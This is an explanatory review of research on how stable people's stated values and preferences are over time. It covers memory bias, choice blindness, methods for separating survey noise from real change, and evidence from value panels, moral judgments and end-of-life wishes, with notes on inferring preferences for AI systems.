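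Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had found much the same in 1970 with a gentler method. They led people to write an essay against their own view while feeling they had freely chosen to, which tends to shift opinions towards the essay. When people were asked what they had thought a week earlier, they gave their new opinion.

The psychologist Michael Ross suggested in 1989 that people reconstruct an old opinion by starting from their current one and asking themselves whether it is likely to have changed. Most opinions don't change much in a week, so "the same as now" is usually a good guess. The guess fails after an unusual event, such as an hour with a skilled debater. People can also wrongly assume that they have changed. In an experiment that Ross published with Michael Conway in 1984, students who had taken a study-skills course of little value expected to have improved, so they remembered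 their earlier skills as worse than they had rated them at the time.

People's self-image also affects what they remember. In five experiments reported in *Motivated misremembering of selfish decisions*, people divided money with strangers and were later paid to recall accurately how much they had given. They tended to remember giving more than they had. The error occurred mainly among people who had given less than they themselves considered fair, and it disappeared when giving less did not threaten their self-image.

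Memories don't always shift towards what people now believe, however. *Self-serving biases shape the relationship between future thinking and remembering of elections* asked American voters to recall, a week after an election, what they had predicted beforehand. Harris voters remembered being more optimistic about her chances than they had been, although they now knew she had lost. Trump voters remembered being more pessimistic about the result than they had been. The study suggests that people adjusted these memories to make sense of their disappointment or relief, but it didn't test that explanation.

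### Accepting someone else's answer as one's own

People sometimes lose track of their answers within minutes. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked why the person had chosen it. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that people failed to object at the time on 87% of these trials, a failure researchers call choice blindness. Some justified the choice with features that only the rejected face had.

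Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did the same with moral opinions. People filled in a paper survey, and the researchers used a magic trick to reverse two of their answers. When people went back over the survey, 69% missed at least one reversal, and many argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, which measured people's pupils as well as their behaviour, argues that many participants detect the switch, and that detecting it and reporting it are separate steps. Someone may notice but stay quiet out of politeness or doubt. People who never formed a clear view would have little to detect.

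A better test is whether a false answer has any later effect, because politeness should wear off. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) reports two experiments with 140 and 232 people in Sweden. Participants marked how far they agreed with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. The experimenter then went over four of the answers with them on a tablet, which had moved two of the four to the opposite side of the scale. Participants could correct any answer, and corrected about half of the false ones. They rated the statements again on paper a few minutes later and once more after a week.

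A few minutes later, the reversed answers had moved 12 to 13 points towards the false position compared with unaltered answers. After a week, the difference was about 5 points in the first experiment and 7 in the second. These averages include the answers that people corrected. If false answers had no effect once corrected, the accepted ones must have moved people about twice as far, roughly 25 points at first and 9 to 15 after a week.

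Strandberg and colleagues report that a week later, 41% to 47% of the accepted answers were on the opposite side from where the person began, compared with 12% to 17% of the untouched answers. That comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect, because people were less confident about the answers they went on to accept, and weakly held opinions cross the midpoint more easily anyway. This problem resembles Chen and Risen's objection, since accepting a false answer partly reveals how the person already felt about the issue. The averages over all reversed answers don't have this problem, because the tablet picked at random which answers to reverse.

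The team also asked half of the participants to explain their answers, including the false ones. When participants accepted a false answer, those who gave reasons moved about 30 points at first and 20 after a week, compared with 20 and 10 for those who only confirmed the answer. People may have persuaded themselves by arguing, but the accepted answers in the two groups may not be comparable, because those who had to explain also corrected more of the false answers. When the team counted every reversed answer, giving reasons made no statistically reliable difference. People who talked for longer about an accepted answer did not move further either.

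A week is also a short time, and the researchers told everyone the truth at the end of the experiment. Strandberg and colleagues note that an earlier study of faces, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, found a change in preferences soon after the switch but none a week later.

### Asking people whether they have changed

If Nadia is asked whether her values have changed, her answer depends on her memory of her old values, which her current values have probably influenced. Suppose she remembers an old rating as a mixture of 60% what she thinks now and 40% what she said then. She rated the importance of income at 70 five years ago and rates it at 35 today, so she will remember her old rating as 0.6 × 35 + 0.4 × 70 = 49. She will then report a drop of 14 points, when the real drop was 35. If she relies entirely on her present view, as Bem and McConnell's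 participants seem to have done, she will say that nothing has changed.

Her memory may still be useful for judging the direction of change. *Productivity and stress recollection inaccuracy* compared what people working from home said about their productivity and stress with what they recalled later. Their recalled ratings were biased towards their current ones, but they seemed to remember fairly reliably whether things had got better or worse. This may not extend to values, where people may want to see themselves as consistent or as having grown.

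A dated record of what Nadia said at the time avoids the problem, but showing it to her can influence her new answer. If an assistant tells her "you said that income matters a lot to you", she may accept this and answer accordingly, even if the assistant inferred it wrongly from a few of her choices. The mistake could then become partly true. It is safer to ask her again, save the answer, and only then show her the old one. She can then say whether the 70 was a slip or something she once believed, although she may be reconstructing her reasons, as people did when they explained why they had chosen a face they had actually rejected.

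## How can a real change of values be told from a noisy answer?

People's memories are a poor guide to whether their values have changed, so researchers compare answers that people gave at different times. The main clue is how agreement between two answers depends on the time between them. If values stay the same and only noise varies, answers given five years apart will agree as often as answers given an hour apart. If values drift, agreement keeps falling as the interval grows. Temporary states make agreement fall over hours or days and then level off.

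Suppose a large group of people rate the importance of a high income, as Nadia did. The correlations between their answers might look like this:

| What varies | An hour apart | A month apart | A year apart | Five years apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Noise and passing moods | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Noise and drift | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.44 |

A correlation only shows changes in people's positions relative to one another. If everyone's rating fell by 10 points, these correlations would stay the same, so researchers also need to compare the averages.

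### Heise's three-wave method

Asking people the same question on two occasions is not enough to separate noise from real change. If the two sets of answers correlate at 0.60, the answers could be noisy and nobody's values changed, or the answers could be more precise and some people's values did change. In 1969 the sociologist David Heise showed that, under certain assumptions, adding a third occasion makes it possible to separate the two.

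Let *R* be the reliability of the answers, meaning the correlation that two answers would have if nobody's values changed in between. Let *s*12 be the stability of the values, meaning the correlation between people's actual values at the first and second waves of the survey, and *s*23 the same for the second and third. The three correlations between answers are then

*r*12 = *R* × *s*12

*r*23 = *R* × *s*23

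*r*13 = *R* × *s*12 × *s*23.

Noise lowers every correlation by the same factor, *R*, however long the interval. Change accumulates, so the correlation between the first and third waves contains both stabilities. Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third cancels the stabilities and leaves

*R* = *r*12 × *r*23 / *r*13.

Suppose the correlations are 0.60 between the first and second waves, 0.60 between the second and third, and 0.48 between the first and third. Reliability is then 0.60 × 0.60 / 0.48 = 0.75. Dividing 0.60 by 0.75 gives a stability of 0.80 per interval, or 0.64 over both intervals. A researcher who treated the raw 0.60 as the stability would think that people had changed about twice as much as they had.

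The method assumes that answers are equally reliable in every wave and that the noise in one wave is unrelated to the noise in the others. It also assumes that how people's values change next depends only on their current values, so someone who has dropped a view is no more likely to return to it than someone with the same current values who never held it.

A lasting mood can break these assumptions and produce the same correlations. Suppose people's values never change and account for 48% of the variance in their answers, while moods account for 24% and noise for the rest. If moods at neighbouring waves are correlated at 0.5, they raise the correlation between those waves by 0.12, to 0.60. If moods at the first and third waves are unrelated, the correlation between those waves stays at 0.48. Heise's method would again give a stability of 0.80, even though nobody's values had changed. If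 a mood lasted through all three waves, the method would make the opposite error and count the mood as part of the person's values.

People's memory of their earlier answers can also distort the estimates. Suppose reliability is 0.50 and values don't change, so all three correlations should be 0.50. If people remember their previous answer and repeat it to be consistent, the correlations between neighbouring waves might rise to 0.60. If the correlation between the first and third waves stays at 0.50, the method gives a reliability of 0.72 instead of 0.50 and a stability of 0.83 instead of 1. It therefore overestimates how precise the answers are and indicates a change in values that didn't happen.

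Even when the assumptions hold, the estimates can be rough. With 200 people, chance typically moves a correlation of this size by about 0.05. If the correlation between the first and third waves were 0.43 or 0.53 instead of 0.48, the estimated reliability would be 0.84 or 0.68. According to *Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability*, this sampling error can be very large when values are unstable, and even minor departures from the assumed process of change can badly bias the result. Some applications have used few people. Valera's *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability* illustrated the method with 74 adults who took a knowledge test once before a training course and twice after it.

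### Do people have opinions to change?

Political scientists have argued about this problem for decades, because people's answers to political questions vary so much. In January and June 1980, interviewers asked the same Americans how the United States should deal with Russia and whether the government should cut services. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) reports that only about half gave the same broad answer both times, and about 30% would have done so by chance. It adds that surveys with three to five waves suggest that almost all such instability is random, with little lasting change. Political scientists have mostly disagreed about where the randomness comes from.

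In 1964, Converse attributed unstable survey answers to people who have no real opinion but answer out of politeness, choosing almost at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that most people do have stable attitudes, and that their answers vary because the questions are too vague to answer reliably.

Neither account involves drift, so this disagreement can't be settled by looking at how agreement changes with the interval between answers. Suppose that half of a group always gives the same answer to a yes-or-no question and the other half tosses a coin, as Converse might expect. Across the group, two answers from the same person will agree 75% of the time on average, whatever the interval. Now suppose that everyone has a stable opinion, but a vague question leads them to give the wrong answer about 15% of the time. Two answers from the same person will again agree about 75% of the time.

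A third answer doesn't help, because in each group about 62% of people would give the same answer all three times. Telling the groups apart takes many more repeats. After ten, half of the first group would never have switched, compared with about a fifth of the second.

Zaller and Feldman rejected both accounts. They objected that "measurement error" was little more than a name for unexplained variation, and proposed that most people hold conflicting considerations about most issues. In their account, people answer an interviewer's question by averaging whatever considerations come to mind, and they are more likely to think of ones they have encountered recently. Nadia did something similar in the earlier example when she recalled three of her ten reasons about a job.

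A 1987 survey interviewed 457 people in May and 360 of them again in June. Half the participants answered policy questions and then said what had gone through their minds. The other half talked about the issue before answering. In May, one teacher emphatically wanted more government spending because of a crisis in education. In June, the same teacher wanted cuts because government was too big, and didn't mention schools.

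About three-quarters of the people who discussed each issue before answering showed some sign of conflict over it, compared with 36% to 48% of those who explained their answers afterwards. The thoughts people reported also correlated with their answers, at about 0.70 on average when they explained an answer they had just given and about 0.40 when they gave their thoughts first. Zaller and Feldman attribute much of this gap to errors in recording the answers of those who gave their thoughts first, and acknowledge that the correlations don't prove that the thoughts caused the answers. The 0.70 figure calls for particular caution because people readily invent reasons for answers they have already given, as they did in the choice-blindness experiments.

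If Zaller and Feldman are right, a real change of values would be a change in the mix of considerations a person holds. A shift in answers caused by question order can easily be mistaken for one. In a Cold War survey they describe, 37% of Americans were willing to admit communist reporters to the United States, compared with 73% of those first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. A researcher who added the question about Russia only in the second wave of a survey might conclude that the public had changed its mind.

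### Measuring the noise in a single sitting

In the newest contribution to this dispute, *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, Jenke and King (2026) blame neither the public nor the questions. They point out that any test of noise needs an interval short enough that nothing relevant changes between the two questions, but long enough that people forget the first. They tried to meet both conditions by repeating a complicated question within a single survey, with similar questions in between. Usually, people chose between two fictional political candidates described by several features. In an earlier study that used this design with 9,472 people, nobody mentioned seeing a repeated question, though some may have noticed and said nothing.

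Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people switched answers when a question was repeated. Jenke and King compared four questions from a major election survey with improved versions and found that none of the changes in instability was statistically distinguishable from zero. Asking the same preliminary question each time, to bring the same considerations to mind, didn't make answers more stable either. This is some evidence against Zaller and Feldman's account, but one preliminary question may have little effect on which considerations people think of.

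Jenke and King conclude that much of the randomness in people's choices is intrinsic to them. In one experiment, they told participants that candidate A had a three-in-four chance of being the better choice, then asked them to vote for four offices. Voting for A every time gives the best chance of being right on each vote, but 45% of participants didn't do so. Across eight versions of the experiment, about half didn't. Telling people the odds should have removed any doubt about which candidate to prefer. But some may have split their votes on purpose, as Agranov and Ortoleva's participants did when they hedged between gambles. The result therefore doesn't show that the randomness was involuntary.

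The 23% also depends on the question. Almost nobody changed their answer about their gender, while 53% gave a different number on a seven-point scale about environmental regulation. When participants had only two seconds to compare the candidates, about half switched.

A researcher could use this kind of repeat as a baseline for detecting drift. Suppose 23% of people switch their answer to a yes-or-no question within one sitting, and 30% give a different answer a year later. Let *d* be the rate of switching from noise alone, and *c* the share of people who have changed sides for good. People who haven't changed will give different answers at rate *d*. People who have changed will give different answers at rate 1 − *d*, because noise sometimes hides the change. The overall rate is

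(1 − *c*)*d* + *c*(1 − *d*) = *d* + *c*(1 − 2*d*).

With *d* at 0.23, a switching rate of 0.30 would imply that *c*, the share of people who had changed sides, is 0.07/0.54, or about 13%, nearly twice the extra 7 points of switching. Some of these people might only have been in a different mood that day, and asking again a few weeks later could help to check this.

### Lasting updates or a return to old views

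Another way to detect drift is to look at the next answer people give after they change one. Suppose Nadia rates the importance of income at 70, and at 40 two years later. If her values have changed, her next answer should be near 40. If she has a settled view and her answers vary around it, the best guess for her next answer is the average of the two, 55.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a test. They predicted each person's third answer from the first two with the formula

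predicted *y*3 = α + β[φ*y*2 + (1 − φ)*y*1].

Here α is a constant, β measures how well the two earlier answers predict the third, and φ is the share of that prediction that comes from the second answer. (This β is unrelated to the consistency parameter in a logistic choice rule.) If people have settled views, both earlier answers are equally informative and φ is 0.5. If people change their views permanently and answer without noise, the first answer adds no information once the second is known, and φ is 1. Heise's method assumes permanent change but allows for noise in the answers, whereas Kiley and Vaisey use the data to decide whether people change permanently or return to a settled view.

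They applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which interviewed American adults three times over four years, in panels between 2006 and 2014. For most questions, φ was between 0.5 and 0.6. For 75 of them, a model with φ fixed at 0.5 described the answers better, so there was no evidence of lasting change for those questions.

One survey question was whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of 2,259 people, 257 changed their answer between the first two waves. If all 257 had settled views, about half, or 129, should have kept the new answer at the third wave. In fact, 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as evidence of lasting change.

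That count is probably too low. If *x* people changed for good and the rest of the 257 kept their new answer half the time, then *x* + (257 − *x*)/2 = 147, so *x* is 37, or 1.6% of the sample. The uncorrected counts put lasting change below 1% for most questions and never above 5%. The same correction would roughly double those limits, but lasting change would still be much rarer than the raw switching suggests.

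Noise also pulls φ towards 0.5, as Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge. The correlations in the Heise example, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.48, would give a φ of only 0.72 even if all the change in people's values was lasting. If reliability were 0.50 and stability 0.95 per two-year interval, φ would be 0.54, within the range Kiley and Vaisey found for most questions. Yet if values kept drifting at that rate for twenty years, the correlation between people's old and new values would fall to 0.60. A φ near 0.5 over four years is compatible with considerable change over a lifetime.

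The test can also miss other changes. The constant α absorbs any shift that moves everyone equally. If people made lasting changes between every pair of waves, their answers would be hard to distinguish from noise. Conversely, a few people who make large lasting changes can raise φ even if everyone else has a settled view.

The exceptions include all six questions about gay rights, where answers showed lasting change during a period when leading politicians were changing their positions. Changes in party membership and churchgoing also tended to last, perhaps because joining a group gives people new friends and habits that keep them there.

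However, people's answers can change lastingly while their values stay the same. The highest φ was for a question about confidence in the people running the executive branch of the federal government. It was 0.95 in the panel where the president changed between the first and second waves, and 0.57 in a later panel with one president throughout. A loyal Democrat could have given a different answer after Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush, and kept giving it, without any change in values.

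Longer surveys have also challenged the view that adults rarely change their values. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) contrasts results from short panels with growing evidence that attitudes and values change after major life events, and uses six long-running panels to try to reconcile the two. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* argues that researchers disagree because they ask whether people change at all, when they should ask how much.

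### Kidney choices over two weeks

AI researchers have begun to look for the same patterns in choices that might be used to train AI systems. The largest such study of moral choices so far is the kidney study by Keswani and colleagues. Of its 1,410 participants, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. Sessions were about 45 hours apart on average, and people who completed all five took a little over eight days.

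In each session, participants chose between two patients in 60 pairs. Each patient had eight features, such as years of life gained, number of child dependents and past violent crimes. Six of the pairs appeared twice in every session. In two of these six, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other. Participants answered these two pairs more consistently than pairs with evenly balanced advantages. The 6–20% of changed answers mentioned earlier is the range across the six repeated pairs.

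The team also fitted a separate logistic model to each participant's answers from each session, much as Boerstler and colleagues had done. They compared the models' predictions on 10,000 random pairs of patients and corrected for chance agreement. Models from sessions further apart in time tended to agree less, with a rank correlation of −0.12 between the time gap and agreement.

Drift would produce this pattern, but the pattern is very weak. A correlation of −0.12 means that elapsed time accounts for less than 2% of the variation in the ranks of the models' agreement. The data also mix different people over different intervals. Someone who completed three sessions contributes three comparisons, while someone who completed five contributes ten, and people with five sessions contribute most of the longest intervals. Comparing shorter and longer intervals within each person would be a better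 test.

Fitting eight weights to 60 answers also adds error. Boerstler and colleagues showed how much models of the same person can differ for this reason by simulating a chooser who never changed. This error should lower agreement equally at every interval, so it doesn't explain the trend over time, though it could hide part of a stronger one.

### The four groups

Keswani and colleagues then divided participants at the median on two measures, how consistently they answered the repeated pairs and how well their models agreed from one session to the next. This gave four groups:

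| Answers to repeated pairs | Models from session to session | Participants | How their models changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Relied on fewer features over time |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Relied on fewer features over time, from a more complex start |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | Used many features throughout |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Used the most features, with shifting weights |

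The team reports a correlation of 0.74 between session number and the total change in the weights, but this is weaker evidence of shifting weights in the least stable group than it looks. The team calculates the total by squaring the change between each pair of neighbouring sessions and adding the results, so it can never fall. If the estimated weight on a feature went from 0.4 to 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and back to 0.4, the total would rise at every session even though the weight ended where it began. Measuring how far the weights in each later session are from those in the first would be more informative, because noise alone would leave that distance roughly constant, while drift would increase it.

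The groups also differed in how well AI models could predict their choices. The team trained a neural network on 80% of each person's answers and tested it on the rest. Its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable one. The gap was 5 points when the team trained GPT-2, a small language model, on everyone's answers together.

Noise alone could produce gaps like these. Suppose one person gives her usual answer 95% of the time and another does so 80% of the time. Even a perfect model of their values would be wrong about the first person 5% of the time and the second 20%, a gap of 15 percentage points even though neither person's values had changed. The number of sessions may also matter, because the team's measure of model stability is a sum over neighbouring sessions. Unless the team adjusted it, people who completed fewer sessions would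 tend to count as unstable. Those people also supplied fewer answers for training, which could make their choices harder to predict.

Errors that grow over time are better evidence of change, because constant noise would not make them grow. Errors grew for the least stable group in the three tests mentioned earlier, which used models trained on the first, third and fourth sessions. For models trained on the second session, the trend narrowly missed statistical significance.

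In the team's regression for models trained on the first session, the error rate for this group rises modestly, by about 4 points between the 10th and the 240th later question, compared with about 2 points for the most stable group. Fading attention could explain some of the increase.

The study's team could test for drift more directly, because six pairs appeared twice in every session. They could compare how often people changed an answer within a session with how often they changed it between sessions several days apart. If the two rates were equal, there would be little reason to suspect drift. If switching also rose within later sessions, fading attention would be a likely cause. The published stability scores combine all the repeats, so they don't separate these possibilities.

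Dropout limits how far any of the results apply. About two-thirds of the people who passed the attention checks didn't provide enough sessions, and those who stayed may have been more careful or more interested than those who left. The study also covered a short span, and Keswani and colleagues would expect larger changes over longer periods. They add that medical professionals might decide differently from the public.

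Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell from choices alone why a person's preferences changed, even with data from several sessions. This applies to the participants described earlier who came to rely on fewer features, and to the least stable participants, who may have been answering carelessly or may not yet have formed a view. To distinguish these cases, the team recommends collecting people's reasons as well as their choices.

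The reasons people give for their choices also need checking. At the end of the fifth session, participants rated how much each feature had influenced them. These ratings matched their choices least well among the people who answered most consistently. Their choices depended on only a few features, but they reported that more had mattered. They may have considered the other features and found that these rarely changed the decision, or they may have believed that a fair person should consider them.

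## How much do declared values change over months and years?

The kidney studies were too short to show much lasting change. Better evidence comes from panel surveys, which ask the same people the same questions over several years. Researchers use them to measure change in a group's average and change in individuals' positions within the group, which can give opposite results. Suppose Nadia, Omar and Ana rate the importance of a high income, then rate it again ten years later:

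| | First rating | Later, if everyone falls | Later, if two people trade places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadia | 70 | 50 | 30 |
| Omar | 50 | 30 | 50 |
| Ana | 30 | 10 | 70 |
| Average | 50 | 30 | 50 |

If everyone's rating falls by 20 points, the average falls too, but the correlation between the old and new ratings is still 1. If Nadia and Ana swap ratings, each rating changes by 40 points and the correlation is −1, but the average stays the same. A system that serves one person needs to detect the second kind of change, which may not show up in the average at all.

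### Basic personal values

Most long-run research on values uses a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. He identified ten basic values, such as security, hedonism and power, and arranged them in a circle with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. For example, power lies opposite universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and for nature.

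*Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people through seven surveys between 2008 and 2020. The surveys used an older questionnaire by Milton Rokeach, whose items the team matched to nine of Schwartz's values. The rank correlation averaged 0.53 between neighbouring surveys, which were one to three years apart, and 0.44 between the first and last. The team didn't correct these figures for measurement error.

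The correlation had already fallen to 0.53 after a year or two, and it fell only another 0.09, to 0.44, over the rest of the twelve years. Noise would produce a large early drop like this, so the 0.44 may overstate how much people changed.

We can roughly separate noise from real change by extending Heise's method to seven surveys. The product of the six correlations between neighbouring surveys is 0.023, which equals the twelve-year stability times *R*⁶, where *R* is the reliability. The correlation between the first and last surveys is 0.441, which equals the same stability times *R*. Dividing 0.023 by 0.441 gives *R*⁵ = 0.052, so *R* is about 0.55. The stability of people's values over twelve years is then 0.441/0.55, or about 0.80.

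This estimate depends on Heise's assumptions, but a different method gives a similar result. Leijen and colleagues also fitted a straight line to each person's ratings over time, which separates the person's trend from the scatter around it. Their published estimates imply an average correlation of about 0.83 between the starting and ending points of people's trend lines.

The questionnaire also affects how stable values appear. Vecchione, Schwartz and colleagues, in *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood*, surveyed 270 people in their twenties three times, at four-year intervals, with a questionnaire designed for Schwartz's theory. The correlations averaged 0.69 between the first two surveys and 0.77 between the last two. Young adults usually change more than older people, so these figures would be surprisingly high if the Dutch correlations reflected only real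 change. The Dutch survey measured power and stimulation with a single item each, which probably made those answers noisier.

Average ratings changed most among the youngest Dutch participants, who were about 16 to 28 at the start. They came to care more about security, universalism, benevolence and self-direction, and less about power and stimulation. Their rating of "an exciting life" fell by roughly half a point on a seven-point scale over the twelve years. However, this group had only 106 people.

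The average rating of hedonism did not change in any generation, but the fitted trends imply that the ratings of about a third of people rose or fell by more than 0.2 points. That is sizeable compared with the initial differences between people, which had a standard deviation of about 0.4.

When one of a person's values changes, others also tend to change. Four longitudinal studies in *The Structure of Value Change* found that compatible values moved in the same direction and conflicting values in opposite directions. If Nadia comes to care less about power, a system has some reason to check whether she now cares more about other people's welfare. Scoring each value relative to a person's average can produce some of this pattern, because a rise in one score then forces others down, but it wouldn't explain why the falls are concentrated among conflicting values.

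### Ageing or generation?

Young and old people may have different values because values change with age, or because the generations have always differed. Leijen and colleagues concluded that generation accounts for most of the difference among adults, but that values also change somewhat over time, mainly in the young. For instance, the generations differed in how much they valued hedonism, but this didn't change over time within any generation.

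Smallenbroek and Stanciu (2024), in *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults*, used the same panel and found few differences between generations. Individuals' values changed throughout adulthood, though faster at younger ages. Their sample of 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 was much larger than Leijen and colleagues' because they included people who had answered only some of the surveys. Leijen and colleagues used only people who had answered all seven, about a quarter of those who answered the first. People who stay in a panel for twelve years may have steadier lives and values than those who leave.

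More data won't fully settle this disagreement. A person's age is the current year minus her year of birth, so researchers can't separate the effects of age, year and generation without making assumptions about at least one of them. The answer matters for prediction, because a 25-year-old will move towards the values of today's 60-year-olds only if ageing causes the difference.

In *Are values stable throughout adulthood?*, Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues (2023) analysed two German panels that lasted 18 and 26 years. They found that values continued to develop in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth. People gradually cared less about power and achievement and more about security, tradition and others' welfare. One panel consisted of highly educated peace activists, but the other represented the general population.

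### What causes lasting change?

One explanation for the effect of age is that people take on roles, such as parent or manager, and come to value what those roles require. Smallenbroek and Stanciu cite studies that link changes in values to migration, raising children, terrorist attacks, the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic. In their own data, values also varied with economic growth and unemployment.

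Studies of a single event usually follow people for only a short time, so a temporary state may look like a lasting change. Someone who rates security higher the month after a terrorist attack may only be frightened. Long panels can show whether a change lasts, but often not what caused it. Smallenbroek and Stanciu left out the 2020 survey because they could not separate the pandemic's effect from the effects of ageing and generation.

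Gradual change is also hard to tell from abrupt change. Suppose ten people each lower their rating of excitement by 5 points when their first child is born, and the births occur in ten different years. The group's average falls steadily by half a point a year, although nobody changed gradually. The straight lines that Leijen and colleagues fitted to individuals would also smooth over such jumps. To find them, researchers need to know when each birth occurred and compare ratings from before and after it. A system that used only the group's average would change its estimate of Nadia's values too much in most years and far too little in the year she became a parent.

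The effect of learning is even harder to isolate, because students whose values change at university are also growing up and leaving home. Attitudes to particular issues may change because deeper values do. *Longitudinal analysis of the relation between changes in human values* (2025) reports that earlier values predicted later attitudes better than earlier attitudes predicted later values, although the effects were small.

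### Appetite for risk

How stable risk preference appears to be depends heavily on how researchers measure it. In *Risk Preference Shares the Psychometric Structure of Major Psychological Traits* (2017), Renato Frey and colleagues gave 1,507 adults 39 measures of risk-taking and retested 109 of them after six months. Some measures asked people how willing they were to take risks, some asked about habits such as smoking, and some were tasks that involved gambling for real money. A general factor based mainly on the self-ratings was very stable over the six months. People's self-ratings correlated only weakly with what they did in the tasks.

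The general factor pools many answers, which removes some of the noise, so its stability doesn't mean that one answer is reliable.

The largest analysis of this subject so far, *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), combined 358 measures from 57 samples, with 579,114 respondents in total. Self-reports were again more stable than tasks, though this varied with the person's age and the kind of risk, such as investing or drinking. Different measures agreed poorly with one another.

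People's choices in a task may seem less stable than their self-ratings only because the task is a noisier measure. Different measures also agree poorly, so if a system asks Nadia how cautious she is this year and infers it from her investments next year, it may mistake the change of method for a change in her.

### Moral judgments

*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) examines moral judgments over a much shorter period. Participants judged the same acts three times, six to eight days apart, in sacrificial dilemmas, where someone can save several people by harming one. With such short gaps, changed answers are more likely to reflect noise or mood than drift.

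Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, compared judgments about these dilemmas with answers to two general questionnaires about morality and found all three similarly stable. When people did change a judgment, he could not easily explain it as a reasoned change of mind. This is some evidence against assuming that every new moral judgment results from further thought.

Over longer periods, broad moral outlooks seem fairly steady. *Ethics-Relevant Values in Adulthood* reports that people's positions relative to others were almost as stable over three years on these values as on personality traits. On average, people became less materialistic and less self-interested. Answers to the abortion question that Kiley and Vaisey analysed were also fairly steady, with only about 11% of people changing theirs over two years.

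### Wishes about end-of-life care

People often record their wishes about medical treatment long before doctors need to act on them. *Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed studies that asked people about these wishes more than once. In 17 of the 24 studies with usable figures, more than 70% of preferences stayed the same. The studies' intervals and definitions of stability differed too much to combine the results into one estimate.

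These percentages don't account for noise. Someone whose wish never changes but who expresses it 82% of the time will give matching answers about 70% of the time, so agreement near 70% can occur without any lasting change. Agreement can also be high by chance when nearly everyone gives the same answer. If 90% of people refuse a treatment, the answers of two randomly chosen people will match 82% of the time.

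Auriemma and colleagues found no consistent link between changes in health and changes in treatment preferences. Preferences were more stable among seriously ill patients than among older people without serious illness, and preferences for refusing treatment were more stable than preferences for receiving it. Much of the evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios (*The stability of treatment preferences*). A healthy person imagining life on a ventilator may be guessing, and those guesses could vary more than the preferences of a patient who has been on one.

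### Do people expect to change?

A system that asked people how much they expect their values to change would get underestimates, according to *The End of History Illusion* (Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson, 2013). The team recruited 2,717 adults through a French television programme's website and asked them to rate Schwartz's ten values. Some then rated the values as they would have ten years earlier, and the others as they expected to in ten years' time.

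The researchers compared how much people expected to change over the next ten years with how much people ten years older remembered changing over the past ten, such as the predictions of 30-year-olds with the memories of 40-year-olds. At every age, people predicted less change than the older group remembered. In another experiment, people said they would pay $129 on average to see their current favourite band in ten years, while others said they would pay $80 on average to see a concert this week by the band that was their favourite ten years ago.

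Jarrett (2013) objected in *The "end of history illusion" illusion* that memories aren't measurements of change. If people exaggerate how much they have changed, their predictions of future change will look too low even when they are right. If they instead remember their old views as too similar to their current ones, as the students in the busing experiment did, comparing predictions with memories will understate the illusion.

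Quoidbach and colleagues tried to rule out faulty memory by asking about things people remember well, such as who their best friend was ten years ago. They also compared their personality results with those of Americans who had taken a personality test twice, about nine years apart. The agreement between the Americans' two tests was 0.52, close to the 0.51 between current and remembered personality in their own sample. Agreement between current and predicted personality was higher, at 0.65, so people seemed to predict too little change.

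However, this comparison doesn't allow for noise. The Americans answered on two separate occasions, whereas the other sample gave their current and predicted ratings in one sitting, when they were in the same mood and could keep their answers consistent. If the American test had a reliability of 0.80, agreement without noise would have been about 0.52/0.80, or 0.65, the same as the predicted figure. Noise alone could therefore explain the gap, though this doesn't show that people predicted correctly, because the two samples took different tests.

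*A Longitudinal Study of Differences between Predicted, Actual, and Remembered Personal Change* (Molouki, Bartels and Urminsky, 2017) followed 155 students for a year and 203 graduating students for four months. It measured predicted, actual and remembered change in each person, rather than comparing different people. Predictions fell short of the measured change by about 0.7 standard deviations, and memories by about 0.5.

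Noise affects this result too, because the team averaged the size of each change and ignored its direction. If noise typically moves each of Nadia's ratings by 10 points, two ratings will differ by about 11 points on average even if her values stay the same. If she correctly predicted no change, she would still seem to have underestimated it. Only a ten-item personality test didn't fit the general pattern, and its two-week retest correlation was 0.92, compared with 0.80 for the shorter test. A single exception is weak evidence, but if noise contributed to the pattern, it would affect the most reliable measure least.

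People's optimism is harder to attribute to random errors, because these mostly cancel out when researchers average increases and decreases together. On most measures, about as many of Molouki and colleagues' participants declined as improved, yet people predicted more improvement on average than occurred.

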